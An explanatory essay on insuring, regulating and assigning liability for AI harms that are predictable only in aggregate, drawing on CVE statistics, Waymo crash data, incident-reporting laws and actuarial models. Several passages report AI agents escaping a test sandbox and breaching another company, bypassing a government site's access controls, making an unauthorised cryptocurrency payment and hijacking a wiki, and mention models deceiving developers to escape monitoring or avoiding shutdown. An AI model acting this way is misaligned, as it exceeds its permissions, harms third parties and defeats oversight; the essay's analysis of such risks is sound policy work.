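# Governing AI risks that are predictable in aggregate but not in instance

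## What it means for harm to be predictable only in total

Some harms from artificial intelligence are predictable in aggregate but not in instance. If we know how many people use AI systems and roughly how often that use goes wrong, we can be nearly certain that some people will be harmed in the coming year, but we cannot say who, when or where. Road deaths, house fires and workplace injuries have long been predictable in the same way, and societies deal with them through a mixture of safety rules, insurance, lawsuits and public funds. For AI, the open question is what mixture to require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

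In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Kaminski writes that people may be certain a system will eventually cause harm without knowing when, how, or in what form. She uses this to distinguish risk from harm as lawyers usually understand it. Courts deal mostly with injuries that have already happened, while people who manage risk have to make decisions before anyone has been injured.

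### How a rare harm becomes a near certainty

Suppose, as a made-up case, that each use of a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm and that people use it ten million times in a year. The chance that any one use passes safely is 0.999999. If the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, the chance that every one of them passes safely is that number multiplied by itself ten million times:

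0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.000045

If each of ten million uses independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 99.995%, and the average number of harms is ten. Yet an engineer or inspector who looks at any single use beforehand has no reason to stop it, because that use is very unlikely to cause harm.

The law of large numbers explains why the total is easier to predict than its parts. As the number of independent trials grows, the average result settles near its expected value, because good and bad luck increasingly cancel out. If one use in a million causes harm, ten million uses a year would cause between seven and thirteen harms in nearly three years out of four, which is still a wide range for budgeting. A billion uses would cause 1,000 harms on average, with a typical deviation of only about 32, or 3%. Insurers rely on the same effect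 when they set aside money for fires without knowing which houses will burn.

The law of large numbers weakens when harms share a cause. The same average of ten harms a year could come from nine years with one harm each and a tenth year with 91, when a single flaw affects every copy of the model. Adding users of the same model no longer smooths the total, since the flaw reaches them too. A fund with enough money for ten harms would seem too large in most years and then run out in the year with 91. Losses that tend to happen together because of a shared cause are called correlated losses. The next section gives a correlation formula that measures how strong the effect is.

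### Software flaws as a real case

Software security has counts that most other areas of AI harm still lack. When researchers find a security flaw in a program, an authorised body can give it a number in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported in mid-November that these bodies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws since January. The figure came from the American security firm VulnCheck, which said that it was more than twice the 2025 total and that researchers had found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported the same milestone.

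Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers find. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own analysis, lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same months. The ratio has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. The recent fall was mainly due to growth in the number of published flaws, which rose 45% in six months while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%.

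Another figure in Garrity's analysis, the number of flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, has barely changed. It was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, against comparable counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. In January 2026, someone could have correctly guessed that the total would be about 200, but not which flaws would be exploited. Three data points are limited evidence, but they illustrate what it means for harm to be predictable only in total.

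The 1.4% compares flaws newly exploited in a period with flaws newly published in it. The two groups overlap only in part, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after publication. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, does not divide one count by the other, because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws without changing the count of exploited ones. VulnCheck (2026) also followed the flaws published in 2025 as a group and found that attackers had exploited 1% of them by the end of that year. That share is easier to interpret, though later attacks can still raise it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported for the news site The Record that Google's researchers, who use a still narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in the whole of 2025. A regime that charged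 developers or paid victims by the number of incidents would first have to settle these definitions.

Totals can also be hard to predict. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast how many software flaws would be published this year. Its median was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The count passed 100,000 with six weeks of the year left, inside the interval but far above the median. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that the 2025 total of 49,972 had already been at the upper edge of FIRST's range. AI tools that search many programs at once were a shared cause that pushed the whole total up. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some of the rise came from two large cataloguers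 adding old records, and that the number of flaws needing urgent repair stayed flat. The median forecast was therefore far too low for published records, but a forecast of the dangerous flaws, which a compensation regime has to budget for, would have been much more accurate.

A shared cause can also expose many victims together. An estimated 100,000 medical providers, with more than 200 million patients between them, use OpenEMR, a free program for keeping health records. In November 2026, researchers published over 100 flaws in it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that within 24 hours attackers began exploiting five of the flaws on decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up in seven countries. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. These were only attempts, since the decoys held no real patient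 records. But an insurer covering 1,000 clinics that all run OpenEMR would hold something closer to one large risk than to 1,000 small ones.

### Misuse and accident

AI can lead to harm through misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, or through accidents, in which the model or its deployment fails and nobody intended the result.

The clearest misuse case in the 2026 reports is a practice with many unnamed perpetrators. In September, according to Greig, Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI to scan software patches and exploit critical flaws. A patch repairs a flaw but also reveals where it was, so attackers can target customers who have not yet installed the patch. One Google analyst thought attackers might find this easier than discovering unknown flaws themselves.

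In one accident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the company's autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) breached another company, Hugging Face. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were running without their usual safeguards because they were meant to stay inside an isolated test environment. The isolation failed, and the company they breached had no part in the test.

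The distinction between misuse and accidents affects both prediction and blame. People who misuse models change their methods when defences improve, so last year's frequency is a weaker guide to next year's than it is for accidents. They are also hard to find, and often could not pay if a court found them liable. After an accident, the developer or deployer is usually known and usually had some control over what went wrong. For victims, however, the two may look much the same. A hospital whose records are stolen has the same bills whether a criminal directed the software or the software escaped from a test, so a compensation fund has reason to ignore the distinction even where a liability rule depends on it.

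### Why approval and lawsuits leave a gap

Approving each AI model before sale, a familiar way to control dangerous products, would not reliably detect harms this rare or limit their total. A tester who tried the made-up model 10,000 times would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one harm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million independent trials with no harms. Even if the regulator measured the rate exactly and approved ten such models, each used ten million times a year, the country should expect 100 harms a year from approved products.

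A regulator could tighten the limit as expected use grows. That would help, though use may grow far beyond what the developer forecast at approval. A regulator who sets any limit above zero also accepts in advance that some people will be harmed, and the limit provides no money to compensate them.

Lawsuits compensate people only after they are harmed, and only if they win. Kaminski lists the usual reasons to expect AI cases to be difficult. The systems are technically and legally opaque, which makes it hard to prove what caused an injury, and programmers often could not have foreseen the particular failure. Expert evidence is expensive, and many people already have difficulty getting to court. A claimant who overcomes these obstacles may still find the defendant judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages).

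These difficulties have pushed lawmakers towards what Kaminski calls risk regulation, meaning rules that mostly apply in advance and aim to reduce harm across a whole system. She compared five American and European laws, bills and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, then in draft. Most relied on impact assessments, in which a company or agency writes down the likely dangers of its system and what it will do about them. None set up a true licensing regime. They did not protect companies from lawsuits, but as a group they offered injured people very little compensation.

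Her explanation is that risk regulation works on populations. One of her examples is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, so the error cut the number of them selected by more than half. The researchers who discovered this called for a better algorithm, which would help future patients but not those who had already missed out on care.

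Kaminski accepts that there are good reasons to use some risk regulation, but objects to using it alone. A regulator who adds up costs and benefits across society may accept a large injury to a few people because many others gain a little. Without lawsuits, regulators and companies also lose a source of correction, because claims show where the rules have failed. Paying the injured would answer only part of this criticism. Kaminski also points out that risk regulation copes badly with harms that are hard to quantify. A compensation fund would have the same problem with discrimination or loss of dignity.

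### Harms that nobody foresaw

The discussion so far assumes that somebody can describe the harm in advance, even if they can't say on which occasion it will occur. The legal scholar Kolt examines cases where this assumption fails. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who popularised it in his study of financial crises. It means an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's "algorithmic black swans" are such events caused by unsafe AI. They differ from the ten harms a year in the example because there is no record of past frequency from which to work out the total. They also differ from an ordinary tail loss, a loss far above the average that occurs in a small share of years, because a designer can at least try to estimate a tail loss.

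Kolt doubts that the market will deal with these harms, because developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and do not bear most of the harm when it spreads through society. He proposes five principles for regulators: explicitly target large-scale harm, use a portfolio of diverse and uncorrelated strategies, prefer strategies that can scale up, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis.

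The word "uncorrelated" matters most here, for the same reason as with losses. If the approval decision, the insurance premium and the size of a firm's reserves all depend on the same test of the model, one mistake in that test defeats all three safeguards. It is hard to know beforehand which safeguards are really independent. It is also hard to decide how much weight to give the worst case, because a regulator can always imagine a worse one and Kolt's principles include no rule for when to stop. The principles do give good reason to hold some money in reserve for events outside the historical record.

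### Four templates, and what each is for

Other fields have built schemes for losses of this general kind, and four of them recur in what follows.

Bank regulators require banks to hold capital buffers, which are funds above the required minimum that absorb losses and may be drawn down in bad times. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer would build up funds in ordinary years to absorb losses in a bad one.

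In a stress test, a regulator specifies a severe scenario and works out which firms would fail and whether they would fail together. The scenario need not be a forecast to serve this purpose.

Pooled insurance collects premiums from many firms and covers whichever ones suffer losses. It works well when losses are independent, but badly when one flaw causes losses at every firm in the same week.

A no-fault scheme is a fund that pays victims who meet set criteria, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Workers' compensation for injuries on the job is the best-known example.

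Preventing harm, surviving it and paying for it are separate goals, and none of these templates achieves all three. Buffers and stress tests mainly help with survival. Insurance and no-fault funds mainly provide payment, although an insurer that charges careless firms more can also encourage prevention. The goals are easy to confuse because each involves setting money aside. Bank capital protects depositors partly because they already have a legal claim on the bank. A stranger injured by an AI system may have no such claim on its developer, who could then owe the stranger nothing despite holding a large buffer and passing every stress test.

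## Estimating the total and the chance that losses come together

Anyone who sets a capital buffer, a premium or a contribution to a compensation fund needs to estimate the expected loss, which is the average loss per year, and how far a bad year could exceed it. Insurers' standard procedure is to choose a unit of exposure, a measure of the activity that could lead to harm, such as miles driven or tasks completed. They count incidents, add an allowance for unreported ones, and divide by the exposure to get a frequency. They estimate severity, the cost of each incident, separately. Finally, they ask which losses could share a cause. The procedure works well for cars and houses, which have long records and obvious units of exposure, but AI has few records of that quality.

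### Driverless cars, where the exposure is public

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 180 in all. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average count. For 180 crashes, that is about 13, so chance alone makes the crash rate uncertain by about 7%.

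The rarest outcomes are much harder to estimate. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. A 95% Poisson interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even after 271 million miles, the high estimate is about fourteen times the low one.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo has to correct for under-reported crashes. American road safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimated total. With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 82% fewer. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the correction and that under-reporting may vary by city.

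The risk per unit of exposure can also vary. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. A company that moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would look more dangerous even if its software had not changed, so Waymo adjusts the human figures to match where its own cars drive. AI tasks probably vary in risk more than miles do. Drafting a letter and administering a hospital's network could each count as one task, so a regulator would have to sort tasks by what the model has permission to change.

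Nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that American rules require these companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS first removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes on public roads. It judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police, so a change of definition can cut the count by more than three-quarters. After this cleaning, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, very close to the company's own result.

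### AI agents, where it is not

OpenAI discloses incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, dating from January to 6 October. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

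Calculating a frequency from the nineteen incidents requires knowing how many tasks the agents completed. The rate was about two per million if they completed 10 million tasks in the period, or about two per billion if they completed 10 billion. Most of the incidents happened in May or June. The models may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may just have run more tasks then or searched those logs more thoroughly.

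Late discovery also distorts the count. The four incidents that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three until August or September. Insurers face the same delay with claims and correct for it by studying past delays. If a company usually discovers 40% of its incidents within three months, four known incidents from the latest quarter suggest that about ten took place. OpenAI's record is probably too short to show its usual delay.

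Some incidents go unpublished even after the company learns of them. A group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

A statistician can estimate how many incidents are unrecorded by comparing two lists that different people compiled. Suppose a regulator lists 60 incidents, journalists list 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The journalists found a third of the regulator's incidents. If they also found a third of all incidents, the true total is 120, and 40 of these appear on neither list. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If the journalists got many cases from the regulator, the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

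Combining public sources without such a correction can mislead. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation organisation METR had an AI agent search public documents and found 24 incidents described in enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from technical reports that Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may have more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its models behave. Charging developers for each published incident would give them a reason to publish less.

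### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the American laws focus on disasters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

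Four kinds of event count as critical:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
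- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The hospital data and the cryptocurrency payment would probably not qualify, since neither caused an injury nor came near the billion-dollar threshold. A report must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to give the number of tasks the model performed or the cost of the damage. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

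New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate defines critical safety incidents in almost the same words, but the deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, says the 72 hours start when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. A new state office will publish an anonymised report every year from 2028.

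The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Companies whose general-purpose models fall into its "systemic risk" category must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be one person's death or serious damage to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. European files may therefore eventually contain many more cases than American ones, but anyone calculating a rate from them would still need a count of tasks.

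The right design for an incident reporting system depends on its purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) set out seven design choices, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and how far a danger must have materialised before it counts. Near misses are more common than disasters and useful for finding weaknesses, but they involve no losses from which to estimate severity. Anonymous reporting may encourage candour, but if the published data also omit which model was involved, nobody can use them to look for shared causes.

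*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a two-track federal database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend, because insurers cannot set prices without data on how often losses occur and how severe they are. The model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others confidentially report hazards to NASA. People who file reports receive some protection from penalties, and NASA removes identifying details before releasing the reports.

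Aviation's voluntary incident reporting system is good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had noticed, but it is a poor guide to how often failures happen. People choose whether to report, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people are aware of a problem. A similar database for AI would need compulsory reports and a count of tasks performed, as well as voluntary reports, before an insurer could use it to set premiums.

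### Frequency, severity and an invented industry

A common way to turn these estimates into a yearly total is the compound Poisson model, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use as their starting point. The number of incidents in a year is random, with an average of λ. Each incident then has its own random cost, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the costs are independent of each other and of the number of incidents, the total for the year has

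mean = λ × μ

standard deviation = √(λ × (μ² + σ²))

Analysts estimate frequency and severity separately because the two require different evidence to estimate and respond to different safeguards. Better monitoring might halve the number of intrusions, for example, while good backups would reduce the cost of each one. Severity is usually harder to estimate because a few very expensive incidents can account for much of the total loss.

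In a hypothetical industry, five frontier developers together serve 10 billion tasks a year. Small intrusions, in which an AI agent breaks into someone's computer system, happen 1,000 times a year on average, or once in every 10 million tasks. Each costs $200,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $600,000. The expected total is $200 million a year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × (200,000² + 600,000²)), or about $20 million. In most years the total should fall between $180 million and $220 million, even though the cost of a single intrusion is very uncertain.

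In the invented industry, there is also a 2% chance each year that one defect affects many customers at once and causes $40 billion of losses. The expected loss is 2% of $40 billion, or $800 million a year. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

| Invented example | Small intrusions | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1,000 a year on average | 2% chance each year |
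| Loss per event | $200,000 on average | $40 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $200 million | $800 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly loss | About $20 million | $5.6 billion |

The two expected losses add up to $1 billion a year, or 10 cents per task, but the industry loses about $200 million in 98% of years and about $40.2 billion in the other 2%. A levy of 10 cents per task would cover the small intrusions and leave about $800 million a year to save, so the fund would need 50 years to reach $40 billion. The chance that the shared flaw causes a large loss at least once in those 50 years is about 64%.

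### Measuring how far losses move together

The shared flaw in the example affects customers all at once. In practice the dependence between losses is often partial, and statisticians measure it with a correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when two firms' losses have no tendency to rise or fall together, and 1 when they move in perfect step. Suppose that n firms each have a yearly loss with standard deviation s, and that every pair of firms has the same correlation ρ. The average loss per firm then has a standard deviation of

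s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

This follows from adding variances, which are squared standard deviations. Each of the n firms adds s² to the variance of the total, and its correlation with each of the n − 1 others adds ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, and its square root is the standard deviation.

With 1,000 firms and no correlation, the result is 3.2% of s, but a correlation of only 0.1 raises it tenfold, to 31.8%. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the result can never fall below √ρ times s, which here is 31.6% of s. Covering 1,000 firms with a correlation of 0.1 therefore smooths an insurer's losses about as much as covering ten independent firms.

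Reliance on a few models raises ρ because firms that use the same model are exposed to the same flaws. Suppose, in another made-up case, that losses have a correlation of 0.5 between firms that use the same model and zero otherwise. If 1,000 firms are divided evenly among 50 models, about one pair of firms in 50 uses the same model, so the average correlation is about 0.01 and the standard deviation of the average loss is about 10% of s. With five equally popular models, the average correlation is about 0.1, as in the calculation above. If one of the five has 60% of the firms and the others have 10% each, the average correlation doubles to about 0.2 and the standard deviation reaches about 45% of s.

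Different models can also fail together, for instance if they run on the same software or if one attack works on several of them. The correlation between losses at firms that use different models is then above zero, so spreading customers across developers gives less protection than it does in the made-up figures.

To estimate ρ, an insurer has to know which models its customers use. According to CSIS, insurers usually can't see this or what customers use the models for. CSIS also says that one model's failure could cause thousands of losses among otherwise unconnected policyholders, and that no insurer has yet credibly priced this risk. This helps explain why many insurers now seek to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies.

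Records of past losses are a weak guide to ρ, even when the insurer has them. A ten-year record from the invented industry would have an 82% chance of containing no shared flaw. An analyst who relied on such a record would conclude that losses were nearly independent and that the expected loss was $200 million a year, a fifth of the true figure.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

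One way to go beyond the record is to study the model itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting from a small test what a model will do when many more people use it. An ordinary test sends each query to the model once and notes whether the answer was harmful. The researchers instead estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a harmful answer on any one attempt. A query that seems safe in an ordinary test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

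Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the highest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

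Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 9 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 160,000. The natural logarithm of this probability has risen from about −16 to −12, which is a quarter closer to zero. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase in queries brings it another quarter closer, to −9 and then −6.75. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then produce a harmful answer about once in 8,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 850. A developer could spot this trend after testing 1,000 queries, without having seen any harmful answers.

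Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution did so 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions they had generated with the model they were testing.

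An estimate within a factor of ten is much better than none, but that is a wide margin for setting prices. If the 2% chance in the invented example could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, the expected loss from the shared flaw could be anything from $80 million to $8 billion a year. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to 10 billion tasks would be a ten-millionfold increase. The researchers think their method would extend to larger scales, but they had no practical way to check. The method also forecasts only how often a model will produce a harmful answer, so someone else must estimate how often such an answer leads to damage and what the damage costs.

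Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach that uses adaptive sampling among a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Using these estimates as inputs to the forecasting method might make its starting points more accurate, but the method would still have to extrapolate from tests to deployment.

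### Asking insurers to price events that have not happened

Testing a model cannot show what would happen if, say, a flaw disabled several ports. *Dark Speculation* proposes having one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly they are. This is meant to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

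Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of their procedure is meant to move some events out of the unimagined group. A public or private agency writes a scenario as a chain of events with named places, actors and actions. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it occurs, while updating their estimates for real events. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the scenario, and starts again with a new one.

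The procedure has a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where the government makes insurers estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in the area where the wind would carry the caesium. *Dark Speculation* outlines a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.

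A precise scenario helps an insurer estimate severity, because the insurer can look up which buildings and employees it covers near that street corner. It helps less with frequency, because the chance of this exact bomb at this exact corner is practically zero. Every added detail lowers that chance further, although a vivid story may make the event seem more likely. Each scenario in an estimate therefore has to stand for a wider class of events, such as any radioactive attack on a large American city. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which should make it harder for the writers' enthusiasm to influence the probabilities. The total will still leave out events that nobody has imagined, however often the groups repeat the exercise.

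The case for the method is based on a mathematical model and worked illustrations. The terrorism exercise shows that a government can make insurers answer such questions, but it mainly covers losses and leaves out the probability of an attack, which is harder to estimate. No such attack has taken place, so nobody knows how accurate the answers are.

In August 2026, Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* called on the federal government to run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks. The insurance system for doing this already exists, so the proposal would be fairly cheap to try. The exercise would have to differ from the terrorism version in at least one way, by asking insurers to estimate the damage to everyone affected and not only their own losses. Otherwise, an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies could truthfully report that a $40 billion AI disaster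 would cost it almost nothing. Insurers have less practice estimating this wider damage, but comparing their answers could still be useful, because a regulator who saw a wide spread among experienced underwriters would know not to rely on any single figure.

### How the estimates go wrong

All these methods assume that the future will resemble what the analyst measured, and in AI that can stop being true within months. The cryptocurrency payment, which involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in September, and by the time Forlini reported it in October, GPT-6 Astra had become the company's flagship. OpenAI had also cut its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. Less access should reduce the number of incidents, while more monitoring should increase the number that OpenAI finds, so next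 year's count could rise or fall without showing whether the models had become safer. Actuaries usually deal with such changes by averaging the old and new records and giving the new one more weight as it grows, which works best when evidence accumulates faster than products change.

Attackers create a different problem because they learn. Jones and colleagues tested queries that did not change in response to the model's answers, and they note that they did not study adaptive attackers. Suppose that one query in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and share it with others. The frequency of harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The losses also become more correlated, since every victim is harmed by the same discovery. An estimate based on ordinary use before the discovery would understate both frequency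 and ρ.

The size of the unreported losses matters more than their number. Suppose the costs of small intrusions in the invented example follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for losses that are mostly modest and occasionally huge. The median intrusion then costs about $63,000, far below the mean of $200,000. Leaving out the cheapest 500 of the 1,000 intrusions would lower the recorded total by only about 6%, while leaving out the ten most expensive, perhaps because the victims settled in private, would lower it by about a fifth. A regulator who can afford only a few audits should therefore look first for large losses that companies have not disclosed.

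## Deciding who must answer for the loss

The five hypothetical developers in the previous section cause $1 billion of harm in an average year, but whether they pay for any of it depends on the law. A liability policy covers only what its holder legally owes, and a capital buffer absorbs only losses that fall on the firm holding it. If a clinic has to bear the cost of its own stolen records, the developer whose model helped the thief has no liability for that loss to insure.

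### Fault, strict and channelled liability

In one of the invented example's small intrusions, a criminal tricks an AI agent into breaking into a clinic's computers, and the clinic loses $200,000. The criminal owes the clinic the whole sum under any rule, but the clinic will probably never find them. Whether anyone else owes the clinic money depends on the kind of liability the law imposes.

Under fault liability, a company pays only if it was careless. The clinic must prove that the developer or the company that deployed the agent failed to take a reasonable precaution, and that this precaution would have stopped the break-in. If both companies were careful, the clinic bears the loss.

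Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. The clinic still has to prove that the model caused its loss, but not that the company failed to take precautions. American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous activities". According to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020), nuclear power may count as one, and strict liability for such an activity covers only the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. For example, a company that stores explosives is strictly liable for an explosion, but not for a visitor who trips over a crate. A legislature that applied the rule to AI would have to say which harms it covers. It should also say whether they include misuse, because courts sometimes treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the real cause of a loss and hold no one else liable.

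Channelled liability makes one party liable for all harm of a certain kind and bars claims against anyone else. Under the international nuclear agreements described in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the reactor's operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, and must carry financial cover. The American Price-Anderson Act gives victims of a nuclear accident a single federal route to compensation. If the law channelled AI claims to developers, the clinic would know whom to sue, and the cloud host and the deploying company would not need to insure against the same event. But a deploying company that had switched off a safeguard would pay nothing unless the developer could recover the money from it afterwards.

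| Rule | What the clinic must prove | Who pays if the criminal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone was careless, and this caused the loss | The careless company, or the clinic if nobody was careless |
| Strict | The model caused the loss | The developer, even if it was careful |
| Strict and channelled to the developer | The model caused the loss | The developer alone, even if the deploying company was careless |

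The choice between fault and strict liability matters most for harm that remains after everyone has been careful. If all five hypothetical developers take every reasonable precaution and still cause $1 billion of harm a year, the victims bear the whole loss under fault liability, while the developers bear it under strict liability. The choice also affects how much AI the developers sell. Under fault liability, a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, however many tasks its models perform, so its prices can leave out the 10 cents of expected harm per task.

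### When the firm cannot pay

Any of these rules can make a firm liable for more than it is worth, in which case the firm is called judgment-proof. Suppose one of the hypothetical developers is worth $3 billion and is solely responsible for the flaw that causes the $40 billion loss. Its owners lose at most $3 billion, because shareholders do not have to pay a company's remaining debts. The other $37 billion falls on the victims or on taxpayers. A backup system that would have cut the loss to $10 billion would have saved other people $30 billion, but it would have saved the owners nothing because they would still have lost their $3 billion.

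The firm does have some reason to make the disaster less likely. At a 2% chance each year, it would pay an average of $60 million a year, compared with $800 million of expected harm. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year but save the firm only $30 million, so on financial grounds alone the firm would turn it down. Managers also care about their reputations and the people they might hurt, so the calculation probably exaggerates how careless a real firm would be.

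Real frontier developers may be worth far more than $3 billion, but a developer's market value can overstate what victims could collect, because much of it comes from expected future profits, and a disaster could destroy those expectations overnight. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports the company's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The filing also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. If a disaster triggered such indemnities, the companies holding them might compete with injured strangers for the same assets.

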